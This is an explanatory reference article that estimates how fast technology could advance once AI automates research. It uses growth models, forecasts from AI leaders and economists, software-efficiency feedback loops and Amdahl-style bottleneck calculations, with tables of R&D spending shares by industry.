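# Could technology advance by centuries per year once AI automates research?

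## What would a century of technological progress in a year mean?

A technology explosion is a large, sustained speedup in technological progress caused by a large rise in research effort. Research effort here means all the thinking that people and AI systems put into research, measured in human-researcher equivalents. It grows slowly today because it depends mostly on the number of trained people. If AI systems could do nearly all of that thinking, research effort would grow as fast as companies can build computers and improve the software on them. Several researchers and company heads expect technology to speed up greatly as a result. Estimates range from a barely visible change to a thousand years of progress in one year, partly because people are measuring different things.

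New technologies reach people in steps. Someone has an idea, tests it by experiment, builds a prototype and works out how to manufacture it, and then the product comes into widespread use. Years can pass between steps. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of space rockets in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later.

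Science covers the first two steps, ideas and experiments, and produces knowledge. Technology covers the middle steps, a working prototype and then a design that a factory can make reliably at an acceptable cost. Output is the quantity of goods and services that factories and workers then produce.

Speeding up one step does not necessarily speed up the next. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, used medicine as an example in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). Even if AI finds a drug candidate within weeks, the drug must still go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval before it reaches patients.

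### The pace of progress

The pace of progress is the number of years of technological progress, at the average rate of recent decades, that the world achieves in one calendar year:

pace = years of ordinary progress achieved ÷ calendar years elapsed

If today's pace of technological progress is 1, a pace of 10 means a century of progress in a decade, and a pace of 100 means a century in a year. "Centuries per year", taken literally, means a pace of at least 200. A year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks at a pace of 10, less than four days at 100, and less than two days at 200.

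In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the lowest of these targets by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The number of transistors on a chip grows a millionfold in four years. Political events speed up too, so the Second World War lasts about seven months and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

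Human thought would not speed up along with technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse add a second version. Technology changes as much as it really did over the full hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, which creates the same mismatch between technological change and time to think. If a century of progress took one year, the intervals in the first version would shrink tenfold again, to about 20 days between the discovery of fission and the bomb test and about three hours for the missile crisis.

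### Who expects what

The best-known forecast covers only biology and medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in these fields into 5 to 10 years. That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, and able to direct laboratory work through a computer. The forecast amounts to between 5 and 20 years of progress per year, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. Amodei summarizes it as a rate of major discoveries at least ten times today's. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reported that he still expected a century of medical progress in ten years.

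His argument rests on how biology has advanced. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things. Many of these discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be a general tool for editing genes. If a shortage of talent caused such delays, more talent should lead to discoveries sooner.

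Amodei also considers faster paces. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which averages 100 to 200 years of progress per year, but he is "very skeptical" of 100 years in one year, even though that pace is no faster. These views are consistent if the limit is a delay at the start. Experiments and equipment take a certain time and need a certain number of repetitions (he lists several such limits on what intelligence can do), so a century of progress cannot happen in the first year after powerful AI arrives. After the delay, many projects that ran in parallel could finish together. A pace is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the period it is averaged over.

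MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader claim about technology as a whole. They think it is more likely than not that technology will advance by a hundred years or "far more" within ten, even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They assume that AI development continues without a collective decision to slow it. They base the claim on a growth model in which research effort drives progress but new advances become steadily harder to find. Under their conservative assumptions about AI, the model yields over 300 years of progress in a decade, or over 30 years of progress per year, before accounting for physical bottlenecks. Their claim and Amodei's central forecast are both closer to 10 years of progress per year than to 100.

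There is less support for 100 or more years of progress in a year. EconoTimes reported Altman as saying that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, because teams of up to 10,000 AI agents might work on a hard problem at once. He named computing power and slow-moving institutions as the limits. His words on the a16z podcast of the same date are closer to an admission that he does not know than to a forecast of 1,000 years. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying it is hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly such models could work: "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". A longer Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), shows that the interviewer introduced the idea of a thousand years of invention in one year. In the same conversation, Altman says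 he has no strong intuition about how much the need for data from the physical world will slow things down.

MacAskill went further than the paper in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said the world might see many centuries of technological development in a decade, "or even 1,000 years", which would mean a century of progress per year. He compared this to a medieval king having to move from bows and arrows to atomic weapons while coming to terms with the news that he descends from apes. The comparison illustrates the size of the change but isn't evidence that it will happen.

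In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents, which also design their own successors, to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within "a year or two". She doesn't give a rate of progress, and the implied rate depends on how long those inventions would otherwise take. If human researchers would have needed 300 years, developing them in two years would mean 150 years of progress per year. If they would have needed 40, it would mean 20 years of progress per year. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay from Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is vaguer still, predicting "dramatic leaps" across science and technology "within years".

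People also claim very large speedups for single tasks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing a drug, which takes ten years on average, might come down to months or even weeks. Going from ten years to one month would be a 120-fold speedup, but only for one kind of product, and a shorter wait for each drug does not mean 120 times as many useful drugs. The three economists add that readers may reasonably discount the views of AI company heads, who could be over-optimistic and who raise money on bullish timelines.

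Most of the sceptics are economists, and they tend to state their doubts in terms of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, or total factor productivity (TFP), its output per unit of combined labour and capital.

- Daron Acemoglu puts an upper bound of 0.55% on what AI will add to TFP over ten years, and 0.90% on what it will add to GDP.
- Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose model lets the slowest-improving tasks hold back the rest, find output only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40.
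- Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to remain indispensable in science over roughly the next ten years, and would already call a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.
- Tyler Cowen and Matthew Yglesias have raised the worry that real-world data and social factors set the speed of progress, so that extra intelligence adds little, though Amodei, who reports this, doubts that either fully holds the view.

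Acemoglu's 0.55% bound conflicts less directly with Amodei's forecast than it seems to. The bound covers AI taking over or assisting with tasks in the existing economy. It leaves out AI transforming the process of science, because Acemoglu thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. His disagreement with Amodei is about that possibility, and the bound is not evidence about it.

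### Three ways to measure it

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the usual measure for a whole economy. Economists treat its growth as a sign of technological progress because it is the part of economic growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. Suppose TFP rises by 1% in an ordinary year. Over a century, it would grow by a factor of 1.01^100, or about 2.7. At ten times the ordinary pace, the same increase would take a decade, with TFP growing about 10.5% a year. By the same measure, Acemoglu's 0.55% equals about half a year of additional progress spread over ten years, or roughly 1.06 times the ordinary pace.

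A second approach is to track the performance or price of particular technologies. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. A fall of that size would take about five years at a pace of 10 and about six months at a pace of 100. The transistor count in their replayed century can be converted in a similar way, since it rose a millionfold in forty years, or doubled every two years.

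| | Pace 10 | Pace 100 | Pace 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a century of progress | 10 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Time for transistor counts to double | 10 weeks | 1 week | under 4 days |
| TFP after one year, if 1% growth is normal | up 10.5% | 2.7 times as high | 7.3 times as high |

Such series are precise, but they cover only technologies that already exist. An index of vacuum-tube quality would have missed the transistor.

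The third approach is to estimate when a particular technology will arrive. Epoch AI argues that almost nobody does this carefully for a world with advanced AI, and proposes a procedure. The forecaster first picks a technology and defines it concretely, for instance a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward. The forecaster then assumes how many AI workers exist, how fast they run and what machinery they can control, and estimates how much time or what resources those workers would need. Epoch AI says a billion AIs at the level of top human experts give a usable lower bound even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, because smarter AIs could do at least as much. Its evidence that such engineering forecasts can work is weaker. It cites Tsiolkovsky's forecast of rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's of communications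 satellites, but it acknowledges that it selected these successes to make the point, and nobody has counted the failures.

These measures can move in opposite directions, and GDP is the clearest example. Epoch AI notes that real GDP growth could fall even under full automation and an explosion of production in every intuitive sense. This is because statisticians weight each part of the economy by how much people spend on it. In an invented economy, people spend half their money on manufactured goods, whose output grows 4% a year, and half on personal services, whose output does not grow. Real GDP grows 2%. If robots then double the output of goods every year, and prices fall so far that goods take only 1% of spending, goods contribute one percentage point of growth and services still contribute nothing, so measured growth halves to 1%. Altman similarly said on the podcast that society could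 become far richer while GDP declines, according to 凤凰网's translation.

Growth in output can also overstate technological progress. An economy that builds a hundred copies of every existing factory multiplies its output without inventing anything. Someone who knew only that GDP had risen a hundredfold would not know whether nanotechnology existed or whether people had left the solar system, the questions Epoch AI thinks matter most.

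Arrival dates are the most direct measure of technological progress, provided that each date refers to a specific stage, such as a first working prototype or a product in common use. But someone must judge when the technology would have arrived without AI, and that judgment is uncertain for anything more than a few decades away. Where a technology already exists, price and performance trends are a more reliable check. Total factor productivity (TFP) is better suited to measuring whether the gains have reached the wider economy.

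On any measure, a single figure for all technology is an average, and the choice of weights can determine the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on this when they argue that a century of progress could happen in a decade with no advance in medicine or high-energy particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. If five fields have equal weight, and one advances at 50 times the usual pace while the other four stand still, the average is 10 times. Much of that progress would be at the science stage of the chain and would not produce a prototype. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that after such a decade people might still not know what makes a good diet, because the ideal trial would take 70 years.

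## How much does progress speed up when research effort multiplies?

Doubling the world's research effort would not double the pace of progress, and the gain would fade unless effort kept growing. Economists describe both effects with the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Its central equation is

growth rate of A = a · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology (usually measured by TFP), R is research effort, and a is a constant that sets the units. The equation has no separate term for laboratories or equipment, so it shows what extra thinking could achieve if physical resources were not a limit.

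The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for "stepping on toes", the loss from duplicated or badly coordinated work when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery by only 68%, and multiplying it by 100 raises the rate about 32-fold.

The exponent β (beta) measures "fishing out", the tendency of later advances to need more effort than earlier ones. If β is 2.4, then once technology has doubled, the same researchers produce less than a fifth of their earlier percentage growth.

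### Evidence that progress gets harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for fishing out. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. How much that number rose between 1971 and 2014 depends on which spending counts as chip research. It rose 8-fold by their narrowest measure for the industry and 26-fold by their broadest.

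"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports a similar pattern in the US economy as a whole. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while growth in total factor productivity has held steady or declined. Growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold. It has also fallen for crop yields, by about 5% a year, and in more than 85% of the listed companies in the sample. In medicine, the years of life saved per cancer publication rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so progress in a field can get easier for a while.

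These figures imply very different values of β. With λ set to 1, each doubling of transistor density raised the research effort needed to keep up the pace by only about 14% (own calculation). For the whole economy, β is about 3.1, so each doubling of TFP raises the effort needed more than eightfold. But TFP takes more than half a century to double at its ordinary rate, while transistor counts double every two years.

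A short commentary, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objects to treating steady percentage growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, and it is unsurprising that this takes more people. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it makes little difference to the forecasts here because they define a year of ordinary progress as a percentage gain. Percentage gains have required more and more researchers.

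There is less evidence on λ. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their baseline, test 0.75 as an alternative, and say there is no consensus. MacAskill and Moorhouse choose 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They lower β from 3.1 to 2.4 to fit the same history, because crowding now accounts for part of the decline in research productivity.

AI researchers might crowd each other less than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent crowding to each expansion bringing in weaker recruits, since the most talented people enter research first. Copies of an AI system would not have this problem. But Bloom and colleagues note that crowding should be worse when effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, and AI research effort would grow very quickly.

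### How growth in effort sets the pace

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate. For technology to grow at a constant rate too, the right-hand side of the equation must stay fixed, which means that R^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. This gives

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Economists call this the steady state, and the economy moves towards it on its own. If technology grows more slowly than this, research effort grows faster than the difficulty of new advances, so progress speeds up. The opposite happens if technology grows faster. With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and effort growing 4% a year, TFP grows 1.25% a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as the ordinary rate.

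A higher level of effort therefore speeds up technology only temporarily, while faster growth in effort speeds it up for as long as the growth lasts. If today's pace of 1 is the steady state for 4% growth, λ and β cancel out of the long-run pace:

long-run pace = ln(yearly growth factor of effort) ÷ ln(1.04)

The natural logarithm (ln) converts yearly multiples into continuous growth rates, and it shrinks large numbers a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a 2,400% yearly increase in AI research effort (a 25-fold multiple) with a 4% increase in human research effort, and so describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster. The ratio between the continuous rates is 82, and this is the ratio that applies to technological progress.

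The table gives this reference's own calculations for several growth rates, with λ set to 0.75. Research effort grows by 4% a year until the start of year one, and at the new rate from then on.

| Growth of research effort | Pace after 1 year | Pace after 3 years | Long-run pace | Years of progress in first decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2.2-fold a year | 1.7 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
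| 5-fold a year | 3 | 20 | 41 | 280 |
| 25-fold a year | 10 | 78 | 82 | 670 |
| 50-fold a year | 16 | 98 | 100 | 840 |
| 2,500-fold a year | 130 | 199 | 200 | 1,800 |

The 5-fold row is the conservative case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of over 300 years corresponds to a 50-fold rise in TFP. Solving their equation exactly gives a 33-fold rise and about 280 years, but the difference does not affect their argument.

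Their other headline figure is that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold. In their calculation, effort first jumps 21.5-fold, which raises the pace of progress tenfold because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Effort then grows 40% a year, ten times the ordinary rate, to hold that pace. If effort grew smoothly instead, they estimate it would have to grow about 100% a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over the decade. The exact figures are higher, at about 120% a year and 2,600-fold over the decade (own calculation). All of these increases are far smaller than the ten-million-fold rise in their conservative case.

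### Delays and sudden jumps

Progress speeds up slowly at first because research effort takes time to build up. After one year of 5-fold growth, effort is only five times its starting level, and crowding and fishing out limit the pace to about 3 years of progress per year. The pace reaches half its long-run value after three years, and the first century of progress takes about five and a half years. Worse crowding would delay the speedup without changing the long-run pace. With λ at 0.4, the pace would take nearly six years to reach half its long-run value.

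A sudden jump in effort has the opposite pattern, with an effect that is large at first and then fades. Suppose effort jumps 21.5-fold and then grows at the usual 4% a year. The pace of progress immediately rises to 10 times normal, then falls to 5 times normal after four years and twice normal after twenty. The first decade brings about 50 years of progress. Getting a century of progress in the first year this way would require a jump of about 5,000-fold (own calculations).

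Some jump is plausible when AI first matches human experts, because companies could immediately run many copies on the chips they already own. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They base this on OpenAI's capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and on tests in which AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

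The world has roughly ten million human researchers. Adding 20 million AI researchers would triple research effort and raise the pace of progress to about 2.3 times today's rate, while adding 200 million would raise it to nearly 10 times (own calculation). One company's present stock of chips is therefore far too small to produce a century of progress in a year, which would take continued, very rapid growth.

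In the long run, each tenfold rise in research effort produces about 59 years of ordinary progress, because effort growing at 4% a year takes that long to rise tenfold. Sustaining 200 times the ordinary pace for a decade would require effort to rise by a factor of about 10^34. In the fastest scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, it rises by a factor of 10^17. Making several centuries of progress in one year would require a much smaller increase in effort than sustaining that pace for ten years.

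All of this assumes that λ stays constant even when effort rises a millionfold, and no historical data can test that. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more conservative equation, in which growth depends on the logarithm of effort because researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises TFP growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times as fast. This equation ignores fishing out, and under it they no longer consider a century of progress in a decade a clear result. How growth responds to very high levels of effort could therefore matter more than the exact growth rate of AI.

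### Where the extra effort would come from

Research effort from AI can grow because there are more chips to run it on or because each chip does more useful work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. It also estimates, largely from prices, that efficiency improves 10-fold a year. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from late 2022, cost $20 per million tokens at launch, and within three years a better model cost about $0.04. Multiplying the two rates gives 25-fold growth a year.

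The 10-fold figure may be too high, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept thinner margins, as the research organisation Forethought points out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is a 4-fold gain a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, which is more than 6-fold a year.

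Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, these estimates give total growth of between 6-fold and 25-fold a year, and long-run paces from about 47 to 82 (own calculation). Because the pace depends on the logarithm of growth, a roughly fourfold difference in growth leads to less than a twofold difference in pace. These figures exclude the benefit of AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think could be much larger.

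Total research effort starts to grow this quickly only once AI supplies a large share of it. If AI effort equals 1% of human effort and grows 25-fold a year, the total rises by just over a quarter in the first year and nearly sixfold in the second.

These trends also need to continue after AI reaches human level. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electricity and other inputs, probably within a decade. Their conservative case assumes that this growth has already ended, that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and that the computing power for running AI doubles each year, which together give 5-fold annual growth. That growth, and the long-run pace of 41 that follows from it, therefore do not depend on larger training runs or on AI speeding up its own development.

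### AI that improves AI

On these estimates, chips and current efficiency trends are not enough to produce a century or more of progress per year. To reach that pace, AI would probably have to speed up AI research itself. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the software further.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows how this changes the growth equation. A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, and research effort equals available computing power multiplied by A. If computing power stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up when λ is larger than β and slows down when λ is smaller.

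Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles. λ and β have different values for AI software than for the whole economy, where r is well below 1.

Forethought illustrates the dividing line with an invented example. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the example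 must stop applying before then.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 to 1.3 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, although two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research, r stayed at these levels and there were no other bottlenecks.

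That timing depends on an average λ of 1.40, which would mean that adding researchers makes each one more productive. If λ is 0.75 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about two and a half years (own calculation). In either case, software efficiency would then double about every two weeks. A pace of 200 for technology as a whole requires research effort to double about every five weeks, so a feedback loop this strong would be more than enough while it lasted.

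Tadepalli's own estimate is close to the dividing line. His model separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks left to people delay the rest if only efficiency improves, and the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22).

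The efficiency figure is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research staff, which has been about 2.3-fold a year at leading AI companies. A small error in either rate could move the result from one side of 1 to the other. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

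The growing supply of chips may also partly explain the high returns in the past. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when computing power was expanding rapidly, and that some improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower. But existing estimates leave out many improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical limits.

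Nobody knows how far away those limits are. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that training a language model takes 100,000 times as much computation as a human uses to learn by adulthood. If better software closed that gap but went no further, and research effort rose in proportion, the total gain would be worth about 290 years of ordinary progress (own calculation). They think software can probably improve far more than that, since nothing suggests that human brains are as efficient as possible.

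The time each round of improvement takes sets another limit. Ord shows that if every round takes at least a fixed minimum time, progress can still accelerate enormously but can never reach the infinite speed that the simplest equations predict. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If new AI researchers arrived only every three months, each generation would have to supply about seven times the research effort of the last to sustain a pace of 200. Computing power currently grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which together would only about double research effort in three months (own calculations).

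## How far do the research tasks AI cannot speed up hold back the rest?

The growth equation in the previous section leaves out laboratories, materials and everything else that extra thinking cannot supply. They matter because speeding up part of a process can never save more time than that part took, a rule known in computer design as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes four months of analysis and then six months of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis instant, the project still takes six months, so it is only 1.67 times as fast.

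More generally, if AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy applies the rule to science. In his example, AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, which makes the whole job about 1.65 times as fast. If AI did that 40% instantly, the whole job would still be only about 1.67 times as fast. By this rule, a hundredfold speed-up requires AI to do 99% of the work instantly.

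Amdahl's law accounts only for time, but research organisations can also move money from work that AI has made cheap to work that is still slow. This raises the limit on how much research as a whole can speed up.

### A model of research as many tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Charles Jones who introduced the growth equation, builds a model that includes this shift of money in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In the model, progress towards an outcome such as a cancer drug or a better solar cell depends on many research tasks. People can do all of these tasks, and machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would.

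Three quantities then determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and a number θ (theta) for how strongly weak links bind. If r is the amount of each task that gets done, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

The value of θ determines the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so doing one task extremely well makes up for doing another badly. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, and at θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. As θ falls further, the task done worst counts for more.

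If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves to 100, their ordinary average rises to 50.5, their geometric mean to 10 and their harmonic mean to 1.98. Even an infinite improvement in that one task would raise the harmonic mean only to 2. Amdahl's law works like the harmonic mean, because the time per unit of work is the reciprocal of speed, and the time for a whole job is the sum of the times for its parts.

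Economists often describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − θ), or 0.5 when θ is −1. When θ is below 0, the elasticity is below 1 and every task is essential.

Jones assumes that laboratories divide a fixed budget optimally among tasks. Suppose a laboratory spends $30 million a year on machines and $60 million on people, and its machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. Under this assumption, when θ is −1, each group of tasks takes the same share of time as of spending, so the machines' tasks took a third of the time. Eliminating that third makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the $30 million it saves on more people, and 1.5 times as many people finish the remaining tasks 1.5 times as fast. Together, these changes make research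 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as fast.

This is why the gain is a square. At θ = −1 and with a fixed budget,

ceiling = 1 ÷ (share of spending on tasks left unimproved)²

The table applies this formula to several cases in which machines and other non-labour inputs initially make up a third of spending. The first four ceilings are Jones's results, and the last three are this report's calculations.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Spending share left unimproved | Ceiling |
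|---|---|---|
| All present non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Half of present non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All non-labour tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |
| Half of non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18 |
| Half of non-labour tasks and all human tasks | 1/6 | 36 |
| All human tasks only | 1/3 | 9 |

The ceiling of 225 assumes that AI does all the human work and that every centrifuge, telescope and building becomes infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour inputs stay as they are, the ceiling falls to 18, and if AI does all the human work but improves no equipment, it is 9.

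Even the smallest of these gains would matter a great deal over time. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about a 1.44-fold increase, would make living standards 50 times as high after 150 years as they are today.

### Breadth matters more than brilliance

In this model, automating more tasks helps more than becoming ever better at a few. If θ is −1 and machines currently do half of all research tasks, Jones calculates that AI must take over roughly half of the tasks people now do to make progress ten times as fast, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 60% of them, machines must also become about 100 times as productive. If it takes over 80%, they need to become only about 10 times as productive.

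A pace of 100 is much harder to reach. AI would have to take over at least 85% of human tasks even if machines were infinitely productive. If it took over 95%, machines would have to be about 95 times as productive as they are now (own calculations).

Automation also achieves little if machines become no more productive. If they took over every human task but were only as productive as they are at their present tasks, progress would speed up 2.25-fold.

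### When money cannot buy more equipment

The squared formula holds only if the laboratory can buy more of whatever is still scarce, at today's prices. Jones considers this a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3% of the economy. It is less reasonable if AI automates thinking in every laboratory at once, since they would all want more microscopes, reactors and test animals.

If the supply of these inputs cannot grow at all, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1 divided by the share of spending that AI does not improve. If that share is a third, research would go 3 times as fast instead of 9. The full ninefold gain requires three times as much equipment.

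Research budgets can also grow, though this would shift the bottleneck from laboratories to the factories that supply them. In Jones's model, progress is proportional to the research budget, and companies and governments would have good reason to spend more if each dollar bought several times as much progress. Tripling the budget would raise the ceiling from 9 to 27 if suppliers could deliver nine times today's amount of equipment. They would have to deliver about 33 times today's amount for a pace of 100, and about 67 times for a pace of 200 (own calculations).

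The fast progress that a high ceiling allows also does not last. Jones's multiples describe the rate of progress just after AI improves, and he expects later gains to be smaller in fields subject to fishing out. The next table combines his ceilings with the growth equation from the previous section, using the same values for crowding and fishing out. The calculations, which are this reference's own, assume that the pace jumps to the squared ceiling at once and that the unimproved inputs then grow by the usual 4% a year.

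| Spending share left unimproved | Ceiling, equipment supply fixed | Ceiling, budget shifted to equipment | Years of progress in first year | Years of progress in first decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 48 |
| 1/6 | 6 | 36 | 25 | 88 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 100 | 47 | 121 |
| 1/14 | 14 | 196 | 65 | 143 |

If AI could not speed up tasks that account for a tenth of research spending, technology could therefore still advance by about a century in a decade, but not by a century in the first year, even though the ceiling is 100 times the normal pace. To sustain that pace, the scarce inputs would have to keep multiplying, or AI would have to keep taking over more of the remaining tasks.

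### Differences between fields

The share of research tasks that AI cannot speed up varies widely by field. Jones expects superintelligent AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. He expects only modest gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

Duraisamy makes rough guesses for two fields. He thinks AI could address perhaps 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, which by Amdahl's law gives a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he guesses perhaps 30%, which gives a 1.4-fold speed-up, because aviation also needs prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, regulatory approval and new production lines. He acknowledges that these shares could change as AI improves. In mathematics, most of the remaining 10% is not physical, so there is no obvious reason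 AI could not eventually address it too.

Spending data are a better guide, though still an imperfect one. Jones takes his one-third share for non-labour inputs from US and international statistics. *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, breaks down companies' spending in more detail. In 2022, salaries, stock-based pay and temporary staff accounted for 68% of the $692 billion that companies spent on research they performed themselves. The other 32% includes equipment, materials, rent and depreciation, but also licences, purchased services and a large category called "other".

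The table shows two versions of the unimproved share, for all industries together and for four individual ones. The higher version counts everything except labour, while the lower counts only equipment, materials, rent and depreciation. The ceilings assume that θ is −1, that AI makes all other tasks free, and that companies can shift their budgets (own calculations from the NCSES figures).

| Industry | All non-labour spending | Ceiling | Mainly physical spending | Ceiling |
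|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 32% | 10 | 13% | 59 |
| Software publishers | 20% | 26 | 5% | 330 |
| Semiconductors | 36% | 8 | 16% | 37 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 46% | 5 | 16% | 41 |
| Biotechnology research services | 51% | 4 | 15% | 44 |

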